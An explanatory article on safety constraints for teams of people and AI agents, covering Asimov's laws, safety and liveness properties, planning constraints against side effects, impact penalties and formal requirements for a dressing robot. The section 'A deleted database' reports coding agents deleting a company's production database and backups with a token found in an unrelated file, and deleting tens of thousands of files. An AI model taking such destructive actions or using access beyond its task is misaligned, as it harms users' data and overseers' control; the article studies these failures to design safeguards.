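# Safety constraints for agent teams that work alongside people

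## Human-agent teams and Asimov's laws

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. A multiagent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. A human-agent team consists of people and agents who depend on one another to complete a joint task. Such teams need safety constraints, which are rules that exclude certain states or actions even when they would help with the task. For example, a delivery robot must not push through a crowd to save a minute, however urgent the delivery.

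A software assistant that manages an office worker's calendar can move her ten o'clock meeting when she is stuck in traffic. To do so, it has to write to six other people (some of whom have assistants of their own) and find a free room. The assistant has no information about whether she is ten minutes away or fifty, and she may not answer messages while she drives. If it guesses wrong, seven people lose an hour or a client takes offense. A robot arm that shares a workbench with a technician poses the same problem, but a wrong guess can break a finger. The arm holds a part steady while the technician drives in the screws, and her hands keep passing through the space in which the arm moves.

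The arm is a teammate rather than a tool like a power drill mainly because its work and the person's are interdependent, though researchers use the word "team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers using a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. They found five distinct kinds of team, and they doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another. The scheme classifies teams partly by how closely the members' work interlocks. In sequential work, one member must act before the next can, while in reciprocal work two members go back and forth. This difference matters for safety rules. "Ask before you act" suits a calendar assistant that makes one change at a time, but it would stall work at the workbench because the arm would have to ask every few seconds. Teaming also doesn't guarantee a better result. *What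 Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two parties working alone.

### Asimov's laws as instructions to a machine

The best-known safety rules for machines that live among people come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. He worked out three laws in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and they first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround." The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to ..." The Second Law requires it to "obey orders given it by human beings," except where an order would conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to "protect its own existence," as long as this breaks neither of the other two. Each law outranks those after it, so a robot must refuse an order to strike someone but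 obey an order to let its owner dismantle it.

Researchers have treated the laws as a design problem since 1994, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how a planning program could obey the First Law. A program obeys a rule by reading variables, such as a distance or a calendar entry, checking whether they meet a condition, and then permitting or blocking the action. But the key terms in Asimov's laws, such as "harm", don't name a measurable state, so a program can't compute whether an action complies.

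Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as tests of a design, and most of the failures he collected come from ambiguous words. "Harm" may mean death, a bruise or hurt feelings. One of Asimov's robots can read minds, and it lies to people because it counts the pain of an unwelcome truth as harm. "Order" is also ambiguous, because a robot has to tell an order from a casual request and then work out what the speaker meant by it. In another story, a robot told to pull a bar toward itself "firmly" bends the bar and wrecks the control mechanism, because it is far stronger than any person.

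"Inaction" is probably the hardest of the three words. To test whether a robot has allowed harm by doing nothing, a program must compare what happened with what would have happened under every other action open to the robot, for every person it could have reached. In one story, robots keep rescuing workers from short, fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation that the job requires, so officials obtain robots without the inaction clause. Clarke points out that such a robot could drop a weight toward someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.

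Even with better definitions, the laws would not account for risk. The First Law is absolute, yet nearly every movement of a robot arm beside a technician carries some small chance of hurting her. Clarke concludes that a useful robot must judge how far it can breach the laws while keeping the risk tolerable, but the laws don't specify how much risk is tolerable.

For contrast, here is a rule that a machine can execute. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot does not run into moving obstacles if it remains in motion only while its distance *d* from every obstacle satisfies

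*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + *V* · *v*/*b*

where *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking deceleration and *V* the obstacle's top speed. The first term is the distance the robot covers while it brakes to a standstill. Braking takes *v*/*b* seconds, so the second term is the farthest the obstacle can travel in the meantime. For a robot that moves at 1 meter per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, near a person who walks no faster than 1.6, the minimum is 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 meters. A working controller adds a margin, because it takes its decisions at intervals and may accelerate between them. An engineer can measure or bound every symbol in the formula. In exchange, "harm" has shrunk to "collision while the robot is moving," and hot surfaces and dropped parts have fallen out of the rule.

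In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006) applied Asimov's first two laws to working teams of people and agents. They named three obstacles: the laws address one robot and one human, their key terms are abstract, and real agents act on incomplete information.

Moving from a pair to a team introduces conflicts that no single agent can detect. Two technicians at one bench may give opposite orders with equal authority. Two robots may each block one of the two ways out of a corner, trapping a person there even though each robot has obeyed the First Law as far as it can tell. Rules for a team therefore have to cover combinations of actions, and somebody has to decide which agent gives way.

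Incomplete information, which Schurr and colleagues made their main subject, undermines obedience as well as protection. The technician knows she is about to reach across the bench, but the arm does not. A minute later, the arm may have information that she lacks, if a sensor in its gripper registers that the part is slipping just as she orders the arm to lift it over her hands. Obeying will injure her if the sensor is right, but refusing may injure her if the sensor is faulty and she has a good reason for the order. Schurr and colleagues argued that an agent must detect such uncertainty and overcome it while still keeping to the laws, which is much more than Asimov's wording provides for.

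### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use the word "safety" in a narrower sense, which makes some of this clearer. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, found that to prove that a program made of several simultaneous processes works correctly, he had to prove two different kinds of statement. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a statement that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Lamport later wrote that safety concerns what a program is allowed to do and liveness what it must eventually do.

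Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. This means that something bad has happened at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in *P*, so the good thing can always still happen. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

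A handover at the workbench shows why separating safety from liveness is useful. The arm must hold the part until the technician has gripped it. The safety requirement is that the arm never lets go before she grips, which it can guarantee alone if its sensor is good enough. Liveness also requires that she eventually grips, which engineers cannot ensure by programming the arm. Much of the difficulty with human-agent teams arises because progress depends on someone the engineers do not control.

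A program that monitors the arm can detect when a safety property fails, but it can never detect that a liveness property has failed, because the good thing may still happen later. Engineers get around this by adding deadlines. "The assistant eventually tells the other participants" is a liveness property, but "the assistant tells them within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation once ten minutes have passed without a message.

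An agent can satisfy safety properties by doing nothing. An assistant that never sends a message never double-books anyone, and a robot that never moves never runs into anyone. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it is trivial to design a controller that is only safe, since it can stand still, or one that is only live, since it can drive at full speed toward the goal through whatever is in the way. They therefore also proved, for a more limited range of surroundings, that their safe robots could reach a destination. This was harder because they had to specify how much an obstacle may obstruct the robot before the guarantee of arrival no longer holds. An obstacle that keeps moving to block each new path can stop a safe robot permanently.

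A robot can also cause harm by standing still. The distance rule above ensures what roboticists call passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest during any collision. But a robot that meets this standard can still stop where an oncoming vehicle has no room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also verified a stricter standard, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. Asimov's inaction clause addresses the same problem much more broadly by forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

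"Runaround" is about a failure of liveness. A robot has a weakly worded order to approach a dangerous spot and an unusually strong drive to preserve itself. It circles the spot at the distance where the two balance, so it attacks nobody but never carries out the order. According to *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), designers of real robots typically treat safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one that may give way. But liveness becomes critical in tight encounters, where robots often deadlock. The paper also describes an ambulance robot and a delivery robot that reach an intersection together. Either could go first without violating a safety or liveness property, but only one choice is sensible. To make that choice, each robot needs to know how urgent the other's errand is, which it can usually only infer.

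### Safety and security

*Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) defines security as a system's ability to deal with threats to its goals that other intelligent agents or systems cause intentionally, and safety as its ability to deal with all other threats to its goals. Many participants in a series of workshops on the dangers of multiagent systems, held between 2004 and 2006, used this distinction. It is a safety failure if the calendar assistant misreads a time zone and moves a meeting to midnight, and a security failure if the text of a stranger's invitation tricks the assistant into forwarding the whole calendar.

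The definition separates safety from security by intention, so an honest but mistaken teammate is a safety problem. Methods for keeping attackers out, such as passwords, permissions and encrypted messages, don't help when a technician gives a dangerous order because she has misjudged a load. A weakness of the definition is that it defines threats relative to the system's own goals, so an injured bystander counts only if the designers made bystanders part of the goal. A safety constraint, as the term is used here, holds whatever the goal is.

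Later work has kept the distinction but shifted its emphasis. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, the program of a 2021 workshop, Chen, Xie and colleagues associated security with worst-case attacks and safety with constraints that a system should satisfy, such as a rule that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians. The two overlap in practice, since the easiest way for an attacker to injure someone may be to switch off a safety constraint. The overlap grows with the number of agents. The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from the software security foundation OWASP, warns that coordination among agents opens new attack surfaces.

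### Sharing the work and the decisions

Two further terms describe how people and agents divide control. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the agent may start a piece of work, take it over or hand it back. The assistant may propose a new meeting time unasked, and the worker may reject it and telephone the client herself. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, during a task, how much it decides for itself. The assistant might move internal meetings on its own but ask the worker before moving one with a client. Handing her that decision is called a transfer of control. Designers have long based such choices on whether acting now is better than waiting for the person's answer. Some machines can't practically wait. *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (2012) describes a spacecraft control system built to run without people because radio signals took too long to go back and forth,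 and criticizes researchers for pursuing full autonomy ever since, as though every machine were in that position. The technician stands next to her robot arm and can share control with it, provided she can see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* traces these three requirements to earlier research on interdependence.

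Engineers first define the constraint for that workbench, for example as a minimum distance that depends on speed. Every agent that uses the space needs a compatible version of the rule, because one robot that backs away from the technician may back into the path of another. Where the rule leaves a question open, the arm leaves the decision to her, and the designers must specify in advance what it does if she doesn't respond. During operation, a separate check, known as runtime enforcement, examines each planned movement of the arm and blocks any that would break the rule. The engineers also have to verify, by testing or mathematical proof, that all of this works for the whole team, including the technician. A proof does not correct mistakes in the definition. If the definition assumes that she moves at walking pace, the arm may still hit her when she lunges for a falling screwdriver, even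 though the proof is valid.

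## Defining harm as a constraint on plans

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, turned part of Asimov's First Law into a test that a program can run. The user lists conditions that she wants to protect, rather than defining harm in general, and a planning program checks each action against the list before adding it to a plan. In one of their two scenarios, a user tells a softbot (a software robot) to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape. In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both agents follow their orders exactly, and they cause damage because the orders omit what should be protected.

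Agents built on large language models still fail in this way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent completes an innocent request but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls in the process. Users can easily miss such damage because they see that the task is done and assume that nothing went wrong.

### The planning problem

A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a goal and a set of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni worked in classical planning, which assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. They also required the description of each action to list everything the action changes.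 For example, the description of moving one block off another must include the fact that the lower block becomes clear, because the planner will not infer it.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how desirable they are. A utility function can express trade-offs that a prohibition cannot, such as how much disk space would justify losing a file. But it makes the agent search for the best plan rather than any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, would let an agent prove that an action is harmless before executing it. Weld and Etzioni judged such proofs computationally intractable, and they found the existing planners that accepted goals about time too slow. They also rejected agents that react to their surroundings without planning,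 because engineers would have to make such an agent safe separately for each goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm.

### Conditions the agent must not disturb

Weld and Etzioni therefore chose a weaker language with two kinds of constraint. The stricter one, dont-disturb(*C*), contains a single logical sentence *C* that the agent must not make false. To protect her documents, the user in the disk scenario could write

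dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or," and *f* stands for any file. The sentence is true of a file if the file has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk, so the agent may delete only archived files.

For the formal definition, let *W*₀ be the world when the agent receives its command, and let *W*ⱼ be the world after the *j*-th of the plan's *n* actions. A substitution *θ* replaces the variables in *C* with particular objects, so *Cθ* is one instance of the sentence, such as the instance about a file named paper.tex. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every *θ*,

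if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*

where ⊨ means that the sentence follows from the description of that world. In words, every instance that was true at the start must still be true after each step.

The rule applies only to instances that were true in *W*₀, so it forbids only new violations. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a constraint that keeps a user's files unreadable to others. If a file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not protect it, but it must not expose any of the others.

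This limit makes any set of dont-disturb constraints mutually consistent. A plan with no actions leaves every true instance true, so it satisfies all the constraints. Rules that require a condition to hold can conflict, as when one requires a door to be open and another requires it to be closed, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules contains a conflict. Ten colleagues could therefore give dont-disturb rules to the same office assistant without checking them against each other for consistency. However, the only plan that satisfies all ten may be to do nothing, which is safe in Lamport's sense but makes no progress.

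Weld and Etzioni's illustration of consistency contains an error. They allow the constraint dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not," and they read it as an order never to change whether *P* is true of anything. But a contradiction is never true in *W*₀, so under their definition this constraint forbids nothing. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)), have the intended effect. For the same reason, if a user protects the condition "the file is encrypted and backed up," the agent may destroy the backup of an unencrypted file.

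### Conditions the agent must restore

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. A softbot that searches old mail has to uncompress the files first, and the user minds only if it leaves them that way. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined restore(*C*). With *G* as the user's goal and *W*ₙ as the world after the last action, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every *θ*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

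The final clause makes an exception for goals that contradict the constraint. If the user asks for an uncompressed copy of a file, the agent should not compress it again.

These definitions strictly rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's goal, and the goal above restore constraints. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting unarchived documents, it must refuse the order. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should do so. The ranking is simple to apply, but it ignores the amount of harm, so a hundred files left uncompressed count no more against an order than one. Weld and Etzioni listed trade-offs among their open problems, along with resources that an agent has to use up to reach its goal. They suggested a further constraint, min-consume, to make an agent use as little as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again require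 the agent to examine every plan.

### How the planner applies the constraints

The planner works backwards from a condition that still has to become true. It looks for an action that would achieve the condition, and then for actions that would make that action possible. Before it adds an action, it calls a function, violation(*E*, *C*), for each of the action's effects *E* and each constraint *C*. The function returns "false" if the effect can't break the constraint and "true" if it always does. Otherwise it returns the condition *R* under which the effect breaks the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects *P* ∨ *Q* and the effect makes *P* false, the function returns ¬*Q*, because the constraint then fails only if *Q* is false too.

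When the function returns anything but "false," the planner can respond in four ways. It can *disavow* the problem if the effect was already true in the initial state. A softbot that creates a temporary file and later deletes it leaves the disk as it was, so the deletion is allowable. It can *confront* an effect that occurs only under some condition by ensuring that the condition is false when the action takes place. If closing an editor destroys a draft only when the draft is unsaved, the planner adds the subgoal of saving the draft first. It can *evade* the violation by ensuring that *R* is false once the action is complete. If none of these works, it must *refuse* the action and search for another way to reach the subgoal.

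In the disk scenario, the softbot considers adding the command "rm paper.tex," which deletes that file. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the violation function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists in the initial state, and it can't confront the effect, because the deletion is unconditional. It can evade the violation by adding an action that archives the file before the deletion, which makes written.to.tape(paper.tex) true. If there is no tape drive, it has to refuse the deletion and look for something else to remove.

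Each call to the violation function takes O(*ec*) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to *e* times *c*. *e* is the number of basic facts (literals) that the action's effects make true or false, and *c* is the number of literals in the constraint when written as "or" clauses joined by "and." The deletion above has one effect literal and the constraint has two, so the planner makes two comparisons. The test is therefore fast, but the search for a plan may still be slow. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options to examine, which sometimes speeds it up. But the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching if none exists.

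The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan for effects that break a restore constraint, adds a cleanup goal for each, and drops any cleanup goal it can't achieve. This procedure can miss a tidy solution. If two actions would reach the goal and only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase and never revisit that choice.

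Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, and part of their explanation was that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. An agent can compress a file again or wash a dish. That claim holds less well now for software agents with wider access. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats irreversibility as a main difference between agents and chatbots, because a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't recall an email or payment that an agent has already sent.

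### Harm through inaction

The constraints so far cover only the agent's own actions. Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm, and Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a person from harming herself. Ordinary software already has a primitive form of vigilance, such as the confirmation prompt before a user deletes all her files.

They proposed adding an argument to both constraints to specify whose actions they cover. With "self," a constraint keeps its original meaning. With "Sam," the agent tries to stop Sam from breaking a dont-disturb constraint and cleans up after him as restore requires. With "everyone," it does both for all other agents.

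They gave three reasons to doubt their own proposal. First, the agent has no representation of what other people are trying to achieve and can't easily tell when they have finished, so its tidying may undo their work. For example, a robot arm that returns every tool to its rack would keep taking away the screwdriver that a technician has just put down to free her hands. Second, they expected people to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. Third, an agent with incomplete information might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent and neglect useful work.

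The lack of information about other people's goals seems the most serious of these objections, because better sensors would not remove it. Two people can make identical movements for different reasons, and only one of them may want help.

### Where the assumptions fail

The definition of dont-disturb compares each later state with *W*₀ and attributes every difference to the agent. That is correct only if nobody else acts. Suppose the softbot confirms that a document is on tape, a colleague then reuses the tape, and the softbot deletes the document. The plan was safe when the planner checked it, but executing it destroys the last copy. At the workbench, the technician can make "the arm is not touching her hand" false by moving her hand. The distance rule that Mitsch and colleagues verified for ground robots avoids this problem by using the obstacle's top speed to allow for its possible movement.

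The definition also assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state, which is not true when effects are uncertain. Requiring *C* to remain true in every possible outcome would rule out almost every movement of a robot arm near a person. Requiring it only in the most likely outcome is far too weak. If each of 100 independent deletions has a 1 percent chance of destroying something valuable, each one passes this test, but the chance of at least one loss is about 63 percent. An agent facing uncertain effects needs a limit on the probability of harm, and therefore a model of choice under uncertainty such as a Markov decision process.

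Incomplete information also weakens the rule that protected conditions outrank the user's orders. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which a user falsely accuses an agent of a mistake and the agent can't inspect the systems that hold the facts to refute the accusation. Agents sometimes damaged correct work, even when they had recognized the evidence that it was correct. A dont-disturb constraint on the finished work would prevent this damage, but it would also prevent repairs when the user is right. The agent can't tell from the accusation alone whether the user is right.

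Agents can each obey a dont-disturb constraint individually but break it together. Suppose a company keeps every file on two servers and gives two softbots the same constraint, dont-disturb(on.A(*f*) ∨ on.B(*f*)), so that at least one copy always survives. One softbot has orders to free space on server A. It sees a copy on server B, concludes that deleting the copy on A would not violate the constraint, and deletes it. At the same moment, the other softbot reasons the same way about server B and deletes the copy there. Either deletion would have been safe on its own, but together they destroy the file. Faster checking would not completely prevent this, since both checks can finish before either deletion begins. The softbots would have to coordinate, for example by locking a file so that only one of them can delete copies of it at a time.

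### Penalties for side effects

A dont-disturb rule protects only what somebody thought to list. For example, a user who worries about her documents may never think to rule out an oil slick on a highway. More recent methods, mostly for agents that learn from numerical rewards, are meant to discourage side effects without such a list by penalizing an agent's overall impact on the world.

Measuring impact requires a baseline state to compare the result with. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces one line of this work to Armstrong and Levinstein, who in 2017 proposed comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues then proposed a concrete measure, relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach compared with the baseline.

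A badly chosen baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If the agent is penalized for every irreversible change since the start, it can reduce the penalty by stopping people from making such changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a person eating food. Weld and Etzioni also used the starting state as their reference point, which causes no trouble as long as only the agent changes things. Once the constraint covers "everyone," a rule that protects the food would make the agent guard it from its owner. To fix this, the 2018 paper uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway.

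Attainable utility preservation, another measure from this line of work, penalizes an action that makes many other goals easier or harder to achieve. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the impact of action *a* in state *s* as

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is the total reward that the agent could expect for the *i*-th auxiliary goal if it took the given action now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, printing the paper and printing the budget, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. Deleting the only copy of the paper lowers its value to 0 and leaves the budget at 10, so the impact is 10/20 = 0.5. If a tape copy exists, the agent can still print the paper after some delay. Its value might fall only to 9, for an impact of 0.05. The measure thus favors archiving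 before deletion, although nobody wrote a rule about tapes.

However, someone still has to choose the auxiliary goals. If those goals concern only the budget, deleting the paper has no measured impact. Doing nothing can also cause harm, so it isn't always a neutral baseline. If a robot arm is holding a heavy part above someone's hands, letting go could injure them.

Penalties also change the order of priority. A designer usually multiplies the impact by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the task reward, so a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any side effect, whereas no goal can outweigh a dont-disturb constraint. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes 2020 work by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent reduces side effects only while staying close to the best performance on its task. This resembles restore more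 than dont-disturb. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) moves back toward a constraint by adjusting the weight during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A bound on frequency suits small, repeated harms better than a single severe one, such as a deletion that ruins a business.

### A deleted database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. In an unrelated file it found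 an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, which it used to send one delete command. The volume held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, leaving Crane with a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens restricted to a single project or environment, but that its process made it too easy to create one with full access. Both accounts agree on the command and that there was no confirmation step.

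A suitable dont-disturb rule would state that every volume must exist or have a backup. Whether it would have stopped the deletion depends partly on how the planner described the delete command. If the description listed only the loss of the volume, the planner would have allowed the command because backups existed. If it also listed the loss of the backups, evasion would have required a copy somewhere else, and without one the planner would have had to refuse. The information about backups was available, since Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all backups. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee pointed another customer to the documented warning that the command is permanent.

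The scope of the rule also matters. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the error is plausible, and a rule that protected only production data would not have stopped an agent that made it. A rule covering all volumes would have prevented the deletion despite the wrong guess, but it would also have obstructed routine work, since developers create staging volumes intending to delete them.

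Even a well-written rule needs a program that applies it. PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and the agent quoted one against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of files, unless the user asked. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it. More importantly, the rules were text for the model to read, and no program checked the command against them before it was sent. Crane concluded that the systems that receive an agent's commands have to enforce the rules. Adding a dont-disturb rule to the agent's instructions would therefore give little reason for confidence. The rule would probably have prevented the loss if it had covered every volume, relied on a complete description of the command, and run as a check that the agent could not skip.

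A complete description of each action may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. In September 2026, a developer told the agent Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone, which is a dont-disturb constraint in plain language. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook links to other folders for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports 614 links and 48,218 lost working files. A planner with the same mistaken model would have concluded from the violation test that the deletion touched only copies, and approved it.

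Making an action reversible gives some protection even when the agent's model is wrong. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted by this kind of command would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. Weld and Etzioni noted in 1994 that people often make environments easier to keep tidy by building in reversible commands. A copy elsewhere can serve the same purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus, and he recovered them through the file-storage service Dropbox. The tape rule, with Dropbox in place of tape, would have permitted that deletion, and only a restore constraint would have required the agent to put the files back.

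## Turning hazards into precise requirements

A softbot can check a dont-disturb constraint because someone has already written it in terms of facts the softbot tracks, such as whether a file exists. Engineers building a robot to work with people usually start with something much vaguer. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) examines a two-armed robot that helps people put on a jacket or surgical gown. One of the robot's system requirements was to "employ a safety executive function at all times," which no program can check. A rule against contact would not help either, since the robot has to touch people to dress them.

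Delgado Bellamy and colleagues divided the task into steps, from confirming that the user wants help to confirming that the jacket is on. To find out what the robot might do wrong, they used SHARD, a method for finding hazards in the design of computer systems. The analyst applies five guide words to each step. *Omission* means the step never happens, and *commission* means it happens when it should not. *Early* and *late* cover bad timing, and *value* covers a wrong quantity, such as too much force. For the step of moving a sleeve toward the user's arm, the analyst would consider a robot that never moves, moves unasked, moves before the user is ready, moves after she has turned away, or pushes too hard.

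They analyzed the user's errors with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working properly. For example, a user might lose her balance, or misunderstand an instruction and step into the robot's path. In the two analyses, they identified 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

Taylor and colleagues later derived 146 requirements in English from these hazards. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) rewrote all 146 in a form that a program can check. An expert on robot-assisted dressing first reviewed the list and explained the situations behind it. Two researchers then wrote the formal versions, and the dressing expert and a specialist in the formal language checked every one.

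### FRETISH and temporal logic

The formal language is FRETISH, a restricted English that NASA's free FRET tool translates into temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven fields of a FRETISH requirement. Every requirement names a component, includes the word "shall," and gives a response (a condition that must become or remain true). The writer can add a scope (the mode of operation in which the requirement applies), a triggering condition, a probability and a timing.

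One of the English requirements was that the robot "shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion." In FRETISH it became

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

FRET turns this sentence into a formula about a run of the robot, which it treats as an infinite sequence of time points. The formulas in the dressing study use four temporal operators:

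| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* ("globally") | *p* is true now and at every later time point |
| F *p* ("eventually") | *p* is true now or at some later time point |
| X *p* ("next") | *p* is true at the next time point |
| *p* V *q* ("releases") | *q* stays true up to and including the first time point at which *p* is true, or forever if *p* never is |

With *lost* for loss_of_user_tracking, *stopped* for motion_stopped, and → for "if … then," the translation is

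G((¬*lost* ∧ X *lost*) → X *stopped*) ∧ (*lost* → *stopped*)

The expression ¬*lost* ∧ X *lost* is true at the last time point before tracking fails. The first half of the formula therefore requires the robot to be motionless at the next time point, when tracking fails. The second half covers a robot that has already lost the user when it starts. "Immediately" means at the same time point in the model, and Chakraborty and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that a physical arm stops without delay.

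The formula also has a gap that is easy to miss in the English. "Upon" takes effect only when its condition changes from false to true, so the robot satisfies the formula even if it loses the user, stops for one time point, and then starts moving again while it still can't find her. For this requirement to keep the robot stopped, the engineers would have to write "whenever" instead of "upon," which gives the simpler formula G(*lost* → *stopped*). Another requirement in the set may prevent the restart.

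The timing word "before" puts events in order. One requirement is that the robot may treat dressing as complete only when it has dressed the user correctly, which FRET translates as

*correct* V ¬*complete*

Dressing can't count as complete until after *correct* has been true. This is a safety property in Lamport's sense, so a robot satisfies it even if it never finishes dressing anyone.

Of the resulting 117 distinct requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before," together 70.1 percent. In earlier FRET case studies, engineers had mostly used "eventually," "always" and "at the next timepoint." The difference makes sense for a robot that must keep reacting to a person and wait for checks before it continues, although Chakraborty and colleagues warn against generalizing from one robot. Only ten requirements set a time limit with "within." Three use "eventually," and four specify no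 timing, which FRET treats as "eventually." A monitor can't detect a violation of these seven during operation unless the requirement applies only in a mode that ends.

### Splitting and merging requirements

The number of requirements fell from 146 to 117 because different hazards often led to the same requirement, even though some English requirements contained several demands and had to be split. For a user who gets in the robot's way, for example, the hazard analysis recommended tracking her position, alerting her at a boundary, "and/or" providing an emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues divided this into three requirements: the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision, alert her when she moves out of its operating range, and make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision.

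Splitting the requirement made it stricter. A robot with only an emergency stop could arguably have satisfied the "and/or" version, but now it needs all three responses. The first of the three was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing, so the two count as one in the total. Because the researchers kept both original records, an engineer who later wants to change the shared requirement can see that two hazards depend on it.

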